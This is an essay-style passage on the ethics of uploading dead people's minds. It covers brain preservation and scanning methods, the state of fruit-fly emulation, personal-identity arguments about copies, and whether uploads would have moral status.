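# The ethics of using the uploaded minds of dead people as tools, workers, soldiers and teachers

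## What would it mean to use the uploaded mind of a dead person?

Mind uploading is the hypothetical process of scanning a particular person's brain in fine detail and then running a computer model of it that thinks and acts as that person did. Neuroscientists call such a model a whole brain emulation. It is also called an upload, and the person whose brain was scanned is called the original. Nobody has uploaded a human mind. If it became possible, the original would normally be dead before the upload first ran, because the scanning methods that come closest to the necessary detail destroy the brain. A person, company or state would then control the files and hardware, and would decide whether to run the upload and for what purpose.

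### From a death to a running upload

Uploading a dead person's mind would begin with stopping the brain's decay. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) describes two methods used now: cooling the tissue with protective chemicals that limit ice crystals, and fixing it with aldehydes, which hold proteins in place by linking them together. Organisations that offer these services report several hundred people preserved worldwide, and nobody has revived any of them. For legal reasons, the procedure starts only after the heart has stopped and a doctor has declared death, and this delay can considerably reduce the quality of the preservation.

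Nectome, a company in Portland, Oregon, claims to have preserved an entire pig brain down to the individual synapses (the junctions between neurons). This result was still a preprint that had not been peer reviewed when Future Timeline published *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026). The procedure begins roughly ten minutes after cardiac arrest, according to Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig To People* (2026), and the company is preparing to offer it to terminally ill people. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Major leap towards reanimation after death as mammal's brain preserved*, clients would donate their brains and bodies for scientific research, and the company would keep them indefinitely in the hope that someone could one day reconstruct the person.

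Ordinary deaths are less controlled than laboratory ones. *Honey, I shrunk the brain* discusses a human brain whose oxygen supply had been failing for two days before legal death, and which then spent three more hours in the cold before perfusion began. Under the electron microscope, the tissue was severely shrunken, but researchers could still identify synapses and some intact membranes.

The next step is to scan the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process. Technicians cut the fixed brain into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces every neuron through them, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a diagram of which neurons connect to which and by how many synapses. The images of a whole human brain would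 fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes).

To turn a diagram of a brain into a working model, programmers give each neuron a set of equations. In the simplest version, the neuron adds up its incoming signals and fires when they cross a threshold. More detailed versions simulate the ion channels in the cell membrane. Each synapse needs a strength and perhaps a rule for how that strength changes with experience, since a model without such rules could not learn. Ideally, these values come from recordings of the same brain while it was alive. Without such recordings, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out, modellers have to infer the values from the brain's structure, which leaves many of them undetermined. This would be the case for most of the dead, because nobody recorded their neurons while they were alive.

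Finally, the model needs a simulated or robotic body that feeds it sights and sounds and carries out its movements. Nobody can compare its behaviour with the original person's until it has one.

At every stage of uploading a dead person's mind, somebody has to decide how much accuracy to pay for, and the dead person cannot object to the choice. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, note that synapses missed during reconstruction could erase or distort memories, which the upload would experience as a kind of amnesia. They expect operators to make different choices, so uploads would vary in quality, and perhaps only the rich could afford the better ones.

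### What the process takes for granted

One assumption is that the mind depends on physical structure that can outlast the brain's activity. This has decent support in the case of memory. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, and 70.5 per cent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strength of those connections. But the median respondent gave only a 41 per cent chance that a well-preserved brain would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, and about the same chance that it could be used to create an emulation. Answers on memory clustered around 75 per cent and around 10 per cent. Only 12.1 per cent of the invited memory specialists and 7.3 per cent of the other neuroscientists responded, two of the three authors work at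 organisations with ties to brain preservation, and the question assumed ideal conditions. In a later survey, the same researchers asked 334 US physicians a similar question, and the median answer was 25.5 per cent.

Uploading also assumes that a model can safely leave out detail below some level, which Koene (2025) calls scale separation in *From Structure to Self*. Nobody knows what that level is. The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986, but no one has yet emulated its brain activity. Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on the problem, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that a wiring diagram alone contains too little information. He would add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

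The last assumption is that a computer that reproduces the brain's causal workings would reproduce the mind. Flux's *The myth of mind uploading* (2026) rejects this, arguing that it confuses a model of a thing with the thing itself. Other critics accept that a model might think but doubt that it would feel anything. This dispute about consciousness bears directly on whether an upload could be wronged. But a model that designs engines as well as the dead engineer did would be worth money whether or not it felt anything, so there could be pressure to use uploads well before people agree on what they are.

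### Where the technology stands

Among animals with complex behaviour, the fruit fly is the furthest along towards being uploaded. In March 2026 Michael Andregg, head of the start-up Eon Systems, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Neuroscientists told The Verge that a few posts and a blog entry were far too little evidence for such a claim (Phonandroid, *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?*, 2026).

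More careful work followed. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) describes a network of 172,433 simulated neurons wired like those of one female fly. The modellers adjusted nothing to improve the result. In *The cyborg fly* (November 2026), Muñoz Arias reported running the connectomes of a female and a male fly in simulated bodies. The models extended the proboscis to sugar and resisted a push on the leg, but they walked on six legs and flew stably only after he added engineered controllers. He also rebuilt another group's virtual fly, which seemed to navigate by smell, and found that its success came from a hand-written rule that used only one number from the nervous system. That result is a reason for caution about the first impressive demonstration of a human upload.

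These failures are partly due to what the map omits. It records how many synapses join two neurons, but not the synapses' exact strength and delay or the cells' electrical properties (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). Mineault concludes that "we have not uploaded flies".

Scientists have reconstructed only fragments of mammal brains. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human piece is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues count roughly 16,000 identified cells in it, of which people have fully checked 104. Nobody has recorded the activity of more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, the threshold Zanichelli's team set for a whole-brain recording. They estimate that fewer than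 500 people in the world work directly on emulation.

Forecasts vary widely. In May 2026, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimated three to eight years for full emulations of the fly and the larval zebrafish, and a few decades for a human. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, the leader of the 2025 emulation report argues that new techniques could produce a complete map of the mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, while researchers in the McGovern Institute article expect it to take 10 to 15. The median neuroscientist in the 2025 survey put human emulation at around 2125. These are guesses about a problem whose difficulty nobody can yet measure, and the earlier dates come mostly from people who work on it. They suggest that some people who arrange to have their brains preserved now are deciding about a technology that others,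 perhaps not yet born, would control.

### Copying, pausing, speed and editing

An upload would be stored data and a program that updates it, and much of the ethical difficulty comes from this.

The holder of an uploaded mind could copy it by starting the same saved state on two or more machines, and nothing in the method limits the number. Each copy would remember the original's life up to the scan, and from then on their experiences would differ. A holder could also start a copy for a single afternoon's task and delete it afterward.

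Digital simulations advance in small time steps, and Linssen and Koene observe that their state is typically well defined only before and after each step. Whoever holds an upload could pause it between steps, save its state and resume it a hundred years later. The upload would not experience the gap, but everyone it knew would have died by the time it resumed.

*Speed.* The time a computer takes to calculate each jump depends on the hardware, but the upload's sense of time would follow the jumps themselves. Its subjective time would therefore equal calendar time multiplied by the speed of the run. At 1,000 times human speed, an upload would experience 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years, in one calendar day. If it were left unattended over a two-day weekend, it would spend nearly five and a half years alone. At a thousandth of human speed, it would experience less than nine hours in a calendar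 year. No computer today could run a detailed human model at anything near 1,000 times human speed, and even simulating a simplified mammalian brain in real time strains current machines.

*Editing.* A holder could alter the upload's stored data, and with enough understanding of the brain might remove a memory, dull a fear or strengthen a liking for work. A holder without that understanding could still make crude edits, but wouldn't know their effects in advance.

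Researchers already routinely edit, scramble and rerun simulated fly brains. Muñoz Arias reversed the sign of certain connections and deleted a smell pathway, because without these edits about 7,900 neurons in the female network kept themselves active. He also shuffled the wiring at five different levels to find out which behaviours depended on it. One search for a walking rhythm took 4,320 runs. Mineault holds that virtual fly brains are not conscious, and on that view none of this harms anything. Doing the same with the upload of a person would mean starting someone thousands of times, often with a scrambled brain. One of the ethical problems Koene lists for the field is that developers would discard imperfect emulations while searching for a good one. The moral questions would therefore begin during development, well before any upload was put to work.

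Files can also spread widely. After the Janelia research campus in the United States released the male fly's connectome, members of the public built demonstrations in which it appeared to play video games, steer a robot and trade cryptocurrency. Mineault thinks the connectome contributed little to most of these demonstrations, but they still give some idea of what people do with a brain map once anyone can download it.

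### Uploads and imitations

An upload differs from an imitation, which is an AI system trained on a dead person's texts, voice or images. Developers can already make imitations. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model learns patterns in the writing and can convincingly reproduce its style and opinions. If a user asks about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the model will probably make up an answer, because the diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. A true emulation of that brain would recall the event or report that it had no memory of it.

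An uploaded mind and a trained imitation could be hard to tell apart from the outside, and mixtures of the two are likely. Several of the fly demonstrations added a flexible trained controller to the connectome, and the controller produced most of the behaviour. A firm with a damaged scan could fill the gaps in the same way and sell the result as the dead person. It would then matter which part of the system produced the behaviour, but a customer talking to it could not easily find out.

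### Four uses and two parties

Whoever holds an upload might run it as a tool, to get a result without regard to its wishes. The Allen Institute article, for example, looks forward to countless virtual experiments and drug tests on digital brains. The holder might also run an upload as a worker. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers using emulations to "scale trusted human cognition" but expressly sets aside their moral status. An army might install an upload in a robot body as a soldier, and a space agency might use one to crew a ship on a voyage too long for living people. A university might keep one as a teacher, so that students could continue to question a scholar who had died.

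Using an uploaded mind can involve the claims of two parties. One is the person who died, who had wishes about privacy, reputation and the use of his or her remains, and who may have given or refused permission in advance. The other is the running upload, which, if it is a mind, could be bored, frightened or in pain. Only the dead person's claims matter when a preserved brain is merely stored, or when the upload is a simple imitation. Once an upload runs, the two parties' claims can conflict. An engineer might sign a contract for a century of work after death, and the upload might ask to stop in the second week. Or a woman might forbid any use of her brain, and an upload made against her will might be glad to exist and beg its holder not to switch it off. Honouring her refusal would then mean ending another person's life, unless the upload is the same person as the woman, in which case she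 has changed her mind.

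## Is the upload the dead person or someone new?

When an upload wants something its original refused, whose wish should count depends on whether they are the same person. Copying makes that harder to decide. Suppose Ruth, a bridge engineer, dies in hospital. A company scans her preserved brain and starts two uploads on the same morning, one in Leeds and one in Osaka. Both remember Ruth's wedding and her last night on the ward, and each believes it is Ruth. Suppose, for now, that both are conscious.

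An upload's exact likeness to the dead person does not settle whether it is that person. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. Philosophers call such twins qualitatively identical but not numerically identical, because they are exactly alike but are two people. The dispute about uploading concerns numerical identity.

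### Why the upload might be her

On the psychological theory of identity, a person continues to exist as long as later memories, intentions and character follow from earlier ones in the right way. An accurate upload of Ruth seems to qualify, since her brain determined the scan and the scan determined what the upload remembers. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, accept this conclusion and compare emulation to regaining consciousness after a coma. They offer it tentatively, as one of a long list of propositions, without arguing for it in detail.

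Chalmers argues that a person could survive being uploaded. Imagine that surgeons replace one per cent of a man's brain each month with silicon circuits that do exactly the same job. After 100 months his brain is entirely artificial. It is hard to believe that any one operation killed him, because with smaller steps that would mean replacing a single neuron could kill a person. So he apparently survives the whole series. The surgeons could do the same work over hours, minutes or seconds, and it is hard to see why the greater speed would kill him. At the limit they replace the whole brain at once, which is much like destroying it and starting an upload.

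An opponent can reply that a person survives gradual replacement because of its intermediate stages, which an instant replacement lacks. Chalmers considers this the best reply to his argument. He leans towards the view that the person survives, but says he is "genuinely unsure" and would hesitate before letting anyone upload him destructively.

Ruth's brain has also stopped working before anyone scans it. In *Killed by bad philosophy* (2010), Hayworth, a neuroscientist who campaigns for brain preservation, argues that this need not matter. To repair some aneurysms, surgeons cool the patient's brain to about 10 degrees Celsius and stop the blood flow for up to an hour. The neurons stop communicating, yet patients have gone on to lead normal lives. Hayworth concludes that people should identify themselves with their stored memories, skills and habits of response, not with their current stream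 of experience. The surgery is good evidence that a person can survive a gap in brain activity, but much weaker evidence that a person can survive uploading, because the surgical patient wakes up with the same brain.

### Why the upload might be someone else

Some philosophers think a person must keep the same brain or body to survive. On their biological theory, a person is an organism, or at least needs a living brain, so Ruth no longer exists and the uploads are new people with her memories. Wang (2026) similarly argues that consciousness depends on the particular body that produces it, so if an upload were conscious, its consciousness would belong to "it" and no longer to "me".

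Chalmers also gives an argument that the upload is someone new which does not rely on biology. Suppose the scan had been harmless and Ruth had gone home afterwards, while an upload started in Leeds. Most people would say the woman at home was Ruth, that she kept her house and her friends, and that the upload was somebody else. But then it is odd to think that destroying her brain would have made the same upload Ruth.

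The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider object that Ruth would have to jump from her brain to a computer without crossing the space between them, which ordinary things do not do. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, quote this objection and answer that minds have no location. They add that even gradual replacement involves jumps, of roughly 10 to 100 microns, whenever an artificial neuron takes over from the natural one beside it. They see no reason why a jump across a room should be fatal if these smaller jumps are harmless. They also argue, as Chalmers does, that the speed of replacement makes no difference, and conclude that either both gradual replacement and scanning preserve the person or neither does.

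Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, disagrees. He argues that a thing lasts only if its earlier states cause its later states from within, which philosophers call immanent causation. If someone collected all the matter of a crumbled Michelangelo statue and put it back exactly as it was, the result would be a replica, because the old statue did too little to cause it. Weber thinks it is reasonable to expect to survive gradual replacement, which keeps a high degree of this internal causation, but not scanning followed by rebuilding, which does not. If he is right, the dead are at a particular disadvantage, because gradual replacement requires a working brain. Unless someone could first revive Ruth's brain, scanning and rebuilding would be her only option.

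In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, Olson imagines two societies that each hold a scan of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain, made shortly before he died. The British society wants to ask a replica the questions it has accumulated over decades. Its members don't want to question Wittgenstein himself, because they fear the interrogation would be traumatic and feel he has suffered enough. The Austrian society wants the man himself, to attract foreign visitors. Both would have to load the same data in the same way, so if people survive uploading, the British cannot make their replica without bringing Wittgenstein back. Olson takes this as a reason to doubt that people survive uploading, since there must be some difference between a person and a copy. Someone who believes they do survive could answer that the British are mistaken about what they are doing. In that case, the holder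 of a dead man's upload could not escape its obligations to him by calling the upload a replica.

### What the second upload does

Ruth's death removes one difficulty, because no living woman has a better claim to be her than the uploads do. This helps anyone who accepts a closest-continuer theory, on which a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her. The Leeds upload would have had no competitor if the company had started only that one, but the Osaka upload has exactly the same claim to be Ruth.

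The Leeds and Osaka uploads cannot both be Ruth. Olson's reason is that if *x* = *y* and *x* = *z*, then *y* = *z*. If Ruth were both uploads, they would be one person, yet one could be asleep while the other was working. Nothing about either upload makes it a better candidate than the other.

The usual fix is a non-branching rule, under which psychological continuity preserves a person only if it leads to a single successor. Under this rule, Ruth would have survived if the company had started only one upload. Since it started two, she is dead, and two new people wrongly believe they are her. Olson calls the rule arbitrary, because nothing that happens in Osaka affects the upload in Leeds.

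The rule looks stranger still if the company waits a year before starting the second upload. Ruth would live in Leeds for that year and then cease to exist because a technician in Osaka had opened a file. Neither the upload in Leeds nor anyone around it would notice. Olson makes the same point with Martians who might be secretly copying his brain as he writes. This consequence is especially awkward for uploads because their holders could copy them so easily. It gives some reason to doubt that Ruth must be identical to a later person in order to survive, though it does not prove that a single upload would fail to be Ruth.

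### Surviving as more than one person

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave up that assumption in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one standard case, a person's two brain hemispheres go into separate bodies and both continue to function. As Chalmers explains, Parfit held that the original person is identical to neither of the resulting people, but has a relation to both that contains what matters in survival. Chalmers considers this the best reply for those who think uploading preserves people. On this view, Ruth has survived as both uploads, although she is not identical to either. Wiley and Koene likewise propose that a mind can split into several descendants "of equal primacy".

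People who accept branching still disagree about what a holder may do with the branches. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) describes two positions. Michael Cerullo and Keith Wiley hold that each branch immediately becomes a distinct person, so ending one would be a death. Others, including Hayworth, identify a person mainly with memories. On this view, deleting a branch might sometimes be permissible if the memories persist elsewhere.

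One of Hayworth's own thought experiments gives some support to Cerullo and Wiley. A researcher tells a volunteer, John, that he will be copied exactly and that one of the two Johns will then get a pin in the arm. John reasons that it makes no difference which. Once there are two of them, the one chosen is afraid and the other is visibly relieved. These reactions make sense if there are now two subjects and only one will feel the pin, though Hayworth takes them to show that people are illogical about the self. Likewise, if the company mistreated the upload in Leeds, that upload would not suffer any less because the one in Osaka was comfortable.

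Parfit's solution may also make uploading less appealing. *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* argues that people usually think they could live on this way because they take identity to be nothing more than a physical or psychological pattern, but their usual reason for wanting to do so makes sense only if identity is something more. Someone like Ruth could then be right that she would survive but have less reason to care than she supposed.

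### What people in the field expect

Between April and June 2025, McKenzie's team surveyed practitioners of biostasis, the long-term preservation of people in the hope of reviving them. The team invited 46 people with past or present roles in research, preservation procedures, administration, funding or advocacy, and received 22 responses. In one question, the team asked respondents to imagine an emulation of themselves, done as well as possible, and to say whether it would be revival and allow their experience to continue. Respondents with no interest in biostasis answered as they thought someone who had signed up for it would.

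| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect that it would be revival | 13 (59%) |
| Lean towards revival | 3 (14%) |
| Unsure | 1 (5%) |
| Lean against revival | 1 (5%) |
| Mostly or fully expect that it would not be revival | 4 (18%) |

73 per cent at least leaned towards revival and 23 per cent at least leaned against it. McKenzie and colleagues warn that "mostly" and "fully" should have been separate answers, and that some respondents may have had particular conditions in mind, such as a certain kind of hardware. They recruited through a conference and their own professional networks, and they expect practitioners to be unusually optimistic, partly for financial reasons. They did not systematically ask respondents for their reasons. Several of the researchers also work for or own shares in organisations that preserve people or plan to.

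Philosophers are more divided. In a survey that McKenzie and colleagues cite, philosophers considered a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds a duplicate elsewhere from new matter; 40.1 per cent called this death and 35.2 per cent called it survival. In an earlier survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers reports, 38 per cent chose survival and 31 per cent chose death. Survival led by 67 per cent to 22 among those who held a psychological theory, while death led by 70 per cent to 12 among those who held a biological theory.

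Asking the uploads would not resolve the disagreement. One practitioner pointed out that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would remain enthusiastic, while an emulation of someone with philosophical doubts could be distressed to learn that it was an emulation. If Ruth had believed that uploading was death, both her uploads might wake up convinced that Ruth had died.

### What each answer changes in practice

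*Property.* If a lone upload is Ruth, it has a strong moral claim to her house, whatever the law says about her death. If it is a new person, the house belongs to Ruth's heirs, even though the upload remembers paying for it. If Ruth has branched, two claimants have equally good grounds for claiming the house. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related AI instances might hold some rights and responsibilities collectively, for example in intellectual property or reputation. That could work for Ruth's patents, though it is harder to see how it would apply to her marriage.

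Suppose Ruth had promised to repay money she owed her brother. An upload that was Ruth would still owe it, but a new person would not, and her brother would have to claim the money from her estate. If Ruth branched into two uploads, both would arguably be responsible for the debt, and either could settle it.

*Consent.* Ruth may have signed an agreement to design bridges for ten years after her death. If the upload is Ruth, it signed the agreement itself, though she may not have been able to bind herself so far ahead. If the upload is a new person, Ruth could at most have given permission to use her scan. She could not have promised the upload's labour, just as a mother cannot promise her adult daughter's. On the branching view, both uploads are equally connected to the signature, but Ruth may have agreed to only one career, not two at once.

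These answers also determine whom the company is using. If uploading is survival, the company has put Ruth herself back to work. If the upload is someone new, the company is using a person made from Ruth, and it uses Ruth only by exploiting her memories and skills, which she might have wanted to keep private. The branching view falls between these two, because each upload continues Ruth's life without being identical to her. McKenzie and colleagues note that people may worry more about running on a system controlled by someone with bad intentions if they think the emulation would be them. But if those people are wrong, someone else would suffer the same treatment.

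Some duties therefore do not depend on who the upload is. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same functioning and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however each came into existence. On that principle, if Ruth's uploads can suffer, the company cannot justify hurting them by saying that they are copies or that Ruth is dead. They also hold that an AI capable of informed consent should not work without giving it. The company would have to ask each upload separately, because the one in Leeds could not consent for the one in Osaka.

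The company would also need a good reason to start the second upload. Depending on which theory is true, doing so could mean that Ruth no longer survives, create another person with a stranger's memories, or leave two people with claims to the same life.

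## Would an upload have moral status, and would every copy count?

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that someone can wrong it. Ruth had moral status when she was alive, and her uploads in Leeds and Osaka would very probably have it too if they were conscious, meaning that they felt pain, boredom or anything else. Many philosophers think consciousness is enough for moral status. Others think it is necessary, and still others think it is neither, according to *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*. On the last view, an upload that felt nothing might still have claims on people, perhaps because it had plans of its own.

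The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) predicts that most uploads would effectively be slaves. He calls this "a great outcome" because he doubts they would feel anything. In his view, humans would be rich and safe, and uploads would experience "no more pain than paper in a paper-shredder". The same outcome would be an atrocity if uploads were conscious and could suffer.

### Why an upload might be conscious

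The main argument that an upload would have moral status starts from its internal structure. Anders Sandberg, a philosopher who trained in computational neuroscience, describes an emulation as having "an internal causal structure that is essentially the same as the original brain" (quoted in Chomanski 2022, *Sims and Vulnerability*). According to functionalism, a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, regardless of the material. If that is true of experience, a system with the same causal organisation as Ruth's brain would have the same experiences.

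Chomanski also reports Tyler Bancroft's argument that brain cells obey the laws of physics, so equations can describe them to any desired precision and a computer can solve those equations. Bancroft concludes only that people must consider the possibility that a simulated brain would be conscious. His premises don't support a stronger conclusion, because a computer can also solve the equations for a hurricane without producing wind.

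Chalmers also uses gradual replacement to argue that Ruth's experience would stay the same if surgeons replaced her neurons one at a time. If she ended up with no experience, it must have either vanished at a single step or faded away, while her behaviour stayed the same. If it vanished, one neuron made the difference between a full inner life and none. If it faded, at some point Ruth had only a washed-out experience of a red bus but sincerely reported a vivid red, although there was nothing wrong with her reasoning. Chalmers finds both outcomes implausible. An opponent can answer that Ruth might well fail to notice the change, because the surgeons are also replacing the parts of her brain she would use to notice it.

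Bostrom and Shulman argue that a plausible theory of consciousness should help to explain why people have the concept of consciousness and talk about it. When Ruth complained of a headache, processes in her brain produced the complaint, and an accurate upload would complain because of the same processes. If the pain helped to cause Ruth's complaint, it is hard to see why the upload's complaint would have a different explanation. Bostrom and Shulman therefore reject integrated information theory, which measures consciousness by how strongly the parts of a physical system constrain one another, regardless of what the system can do. On that theory, an ordinary computer might run a perfect emulation and have almost no experience.

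### Why it might feel nothing

Caplan argues that convincing words are poor evidence of feeling. In a 2016 Econlib essay, he points out that a diary contains claims to have feelings, and that *War and Peace* expresses more complex feelings than the typical person does. Yet nobody thinks books are conscious, while almost everyone thinks mice are. This is a good reason not to infer feelings from an imitation's fluent conversation. It is a weaker objection to the view that an upload would be conscious, because an upload, unlike a diary, would reproduce the mechanism that produced the original person's words.

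The philosopher John Searle, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), denied that even copying the mechanism in software would be enough to produce a mind. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book for manipulating the symbols. The man gives good answers without understanding them. Some critics replied that a program which simulated a Chinese speaker's neurons would be different. Searle then imagined the man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, so that the water flowed in the same pattern as the signals in a Chinese speaker's brain. He thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understood Chinese. In his view, just as a simulated fire doesn't burn anything, the pipes copy the pattern of the brain's activity but lack its power to cause mental states.

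Whether this is a good objection depends on what consciousness is. A simulated fire is not hot, but a simulated calculator really does add, and functionalists think minds are more like calculators in this respect. Searle's example is persuasive largely because it is hard to imagine feelings in plumbing, but it is also hard to explain how feelings arise in brain tissue.

A more recent critique comes from Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and more*. He accepts that beliefs seem to be functional. If perception never caused a state, and the state never affected action or reasoning, it would be hard to call it a belief. But he finds it much less clear that experiencing something as green consists in playing a role of this kind. *Everything and More* compares three theories of what makes a mental state conscious:

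- Higher-order thought theory holds that a state is conscious when the person has a suitable thought about it.
- Global workspace theory holds that a state is conscious when the brain makes its content available to many other processes, such as memory and speech.
- The biological theory holds that consciousness arises from the exchange of information between electrical and chemical signals, and that the brain's own hardware is essential to it.

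An upload could be conscious under either of the first two theories if it reproduced the relevant processes. It would feel nothing under the biological theory, which Mandelbaum favours, because the computer running it would represent neurotransmitters as numbers rather than contain them.

Mandelbaum also argues that a wiring diagram leaves out things that affect the mind, such as testosterone. The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote a book about a future economy of uploads, replies in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems* that supporters of emulation have long expected to need more than the wiring. This is a fair answer if the missing chemistry matters only for its effects, because programmers could add it to the model. It does not answer the biological theory, which holds that simulated chemistry would not help.

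Mandelbaum and Hanson also disagree about whether an upload without feelings would behave normally. Mandelbaum suspects that desire may require experience, in which case an unconscious upload might have no motives and do nothing on its own. Hanson answers that an emulation by definition behaves as the original would, so an employer could use it whether or not its motives were real. One of Mandelbaum's former students objected under Hanson's post that an upload made from the wiring alone might behave quite differently from a lively original. If so, listlessness would be some evidence that something was missing. But a lively upload would prove little, because it might copy the behaviour better and still feel nothing. Hanson says that other people would remain unsure whether an upload was conscious, however strongly it believed that it was.

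### Equal status and equal treatment

Bostrom and Shulman propose two principles against ranking conscious uploads below humans because they run on computers or because nobody gave birth to them. Both principles apply to two beings with "the same functionality and the same conscious experience". Under the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, they have the same moral status if they "differ only in the substrate of their implementation", for example because one has neurons and the other has silicon chips. Under the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, they have the same moral status if they "differ only in how they came into existence", so an upload would not have a lower status because it was made from a scan.

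Neither principle shows that uploads are conscious. A follower of Searle could accept both and still deny that Ruth's uploads have moral status, because in his view they do not share her experience. Bostrom and Shulman also mention possible exceptions. The philosopher Mary Anne Warren, for instance, holds that pets and human babies gain moral status from their relationships with people, so two beings with identical minds might differ in status if only one had such relationships.

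Equal moral status also does not require identical treatment. Bostrom and Shulman note that a doctor might give a life-saving treatment to a younger patient because that patient would benefit more, and that parents may have special duties to their own children. Copying creates further reasons for different rules. If a party could start ten thousand copies of a loyal supporter the night before an election, giving each a vote would let the party decide the result. Bostrom and Shulman therefore allow that a state might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, even if each had the same moral status as anyone else. *The stakes of AI moral status* describes how to allocate votes among copies as one question that would probably remain even if everyone agreed that some AIs matter morally.

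### How to act under doubt

If uploading becomes possible, the people who hold uploads will probably have to decide how to treat them before anyone knows whether uploads can feel. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, considers the moral status of virtual animals uncertain and proposes a principle of analogy for them. He told Gizmodo that the safest course may be to assume an emulation has the same kinds of mental processes as the original animal. Researchers would then treat an emulated mouse as they should treat a real one. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he suggests that they could give it virtual painkillers or leave the pain system out of the model.

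Sandberg gives the same advice about human uploads. He thinks it is better to assume that they feel and deserve rights, even if people doubt it, because people will probably not agree on whether software can suffer or have an easy way to prove it. The company may torture people if it wrongly assumes that Ruth's uploads cannot suffer, whereas the opposite mistake loses it some work. Sandberg hopes that asking a human emulation whether it is conscious and in pain would provide useful evidence. But the answer could not settle the matter, because both Searle and Hanson would expect a faithful emulation to say yes.

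The main objection to Sandberg's principle is that, if uploads feel nothing, following it could harm people and benefit no one. If researchers refused to run painful drug trials on emulations, for example, living patients might wait longer for a treatment. Caplan calls it "nonsense on stilts" to give up human welfare for the sake of AIs that have no experiences. He is right that this would be a real loss. A holder who is unsure whether an upload has experiences can weigh the possible loss on each side by its likelihood.

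Suppose the company tests 500 new servers by running a copy of Ruth's upload on each. Each copy spends 40 subjective hours dealing with a simulated bridge collapse, frightened and without rest. The only other test would cause the company's human staff 600 hours of equally severe hardship. The managers think there is a 20 per cent chance that uploads are conscious.

- If uploads are conscious, the test causes 500 × 40 = 20,000 hours of hardship.
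- Allowing for the managers' doubt, the expected hardship is 0.2 × 20,000 = 4,000 hours.

This is more than six times the hardship to the staff, so on these figures the company should not use the uploads. The two options would involve equal expected hardship if the probability of consciousness were 3 per cent. A sceptic who put it at 1 per cent would expect only 200 hours of hardship from the uploads and would choose to use them. Faster servers would not change the result, because a copy run at 1,000 times human speed would finish in 2.4 minutes but still live through 40 hours.

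One problem with this method is that nobody knows how to arrive at the 20 per cent. Another is that large numbers of copies can outweigh almost any doubt. With ten million copies, even a one in 10,000 chance of consciousness gives 40,000 expected hours. The calculation also leaves out consent. If a hunter thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a person is behind a bush, he should not shoot, however much he needs the meat. Similarly, a serious chance that Ruth's uploads are people may be enough reason to ask them before using them.

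### Whether identical copies add up

The company's calculation assumes that 500 copies suffer 500 times as much as one. Bostrom and Shulman agree, holding that, other things being equal, two runs of the same program produce "twice as much" conscious experience as one, even if the experiences are exactly alike.

The physicist Adrian Kent is less sure that every copy would count. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) imagines that scientists have just enough time to scan the intact brains of a group of terminally ill 21-year-olds. The scientists could then emulate the rest of one woman's life, Alice's, *N* times, or emulate *N* different people once each. Each emulation runs in a rich simulated world on an isolated computer and affects nothing outside it. Alice's runs all have the same inputs, including the same random numbers, so they never differ. Kent assumes that the emulations are conscious,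 that they preserve identity and that every life is equally good.

If one such life has value *V* and values simply add up, *N* runs of Alice are worth *NV*, the same as *N* different people. Emulating Alice repeatedly would then be better than emulating *N* people, because it requires only one scan. Kent finds this hard to accept and describes two alternatives. Under replication inferiority, the weaker view, the repeated runs are worth less than *N* different lives. Under replication futility, the stronger view, they are worth no more than a single run. It seems to make no difference whether the runs are simultaneous or consecutive.

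One reason for replication futility is that identical runs might not be separate experiences. Kent argues that if only the information processing matters to consciousness, it may not matter how many machines carry it out. It is also hard to say what counts as one machine, since someone could divide every wire of a circuit lengthwise and describe the result as several computers running in parallel. This is awkward for functionalists such as Bostrom and Shulman, because the idea that makes a conscious upload plausible also gives some support to counting identical uploads as one. They could answer that two calculators working out the same sum perform two calculations, even though they get the same answer.

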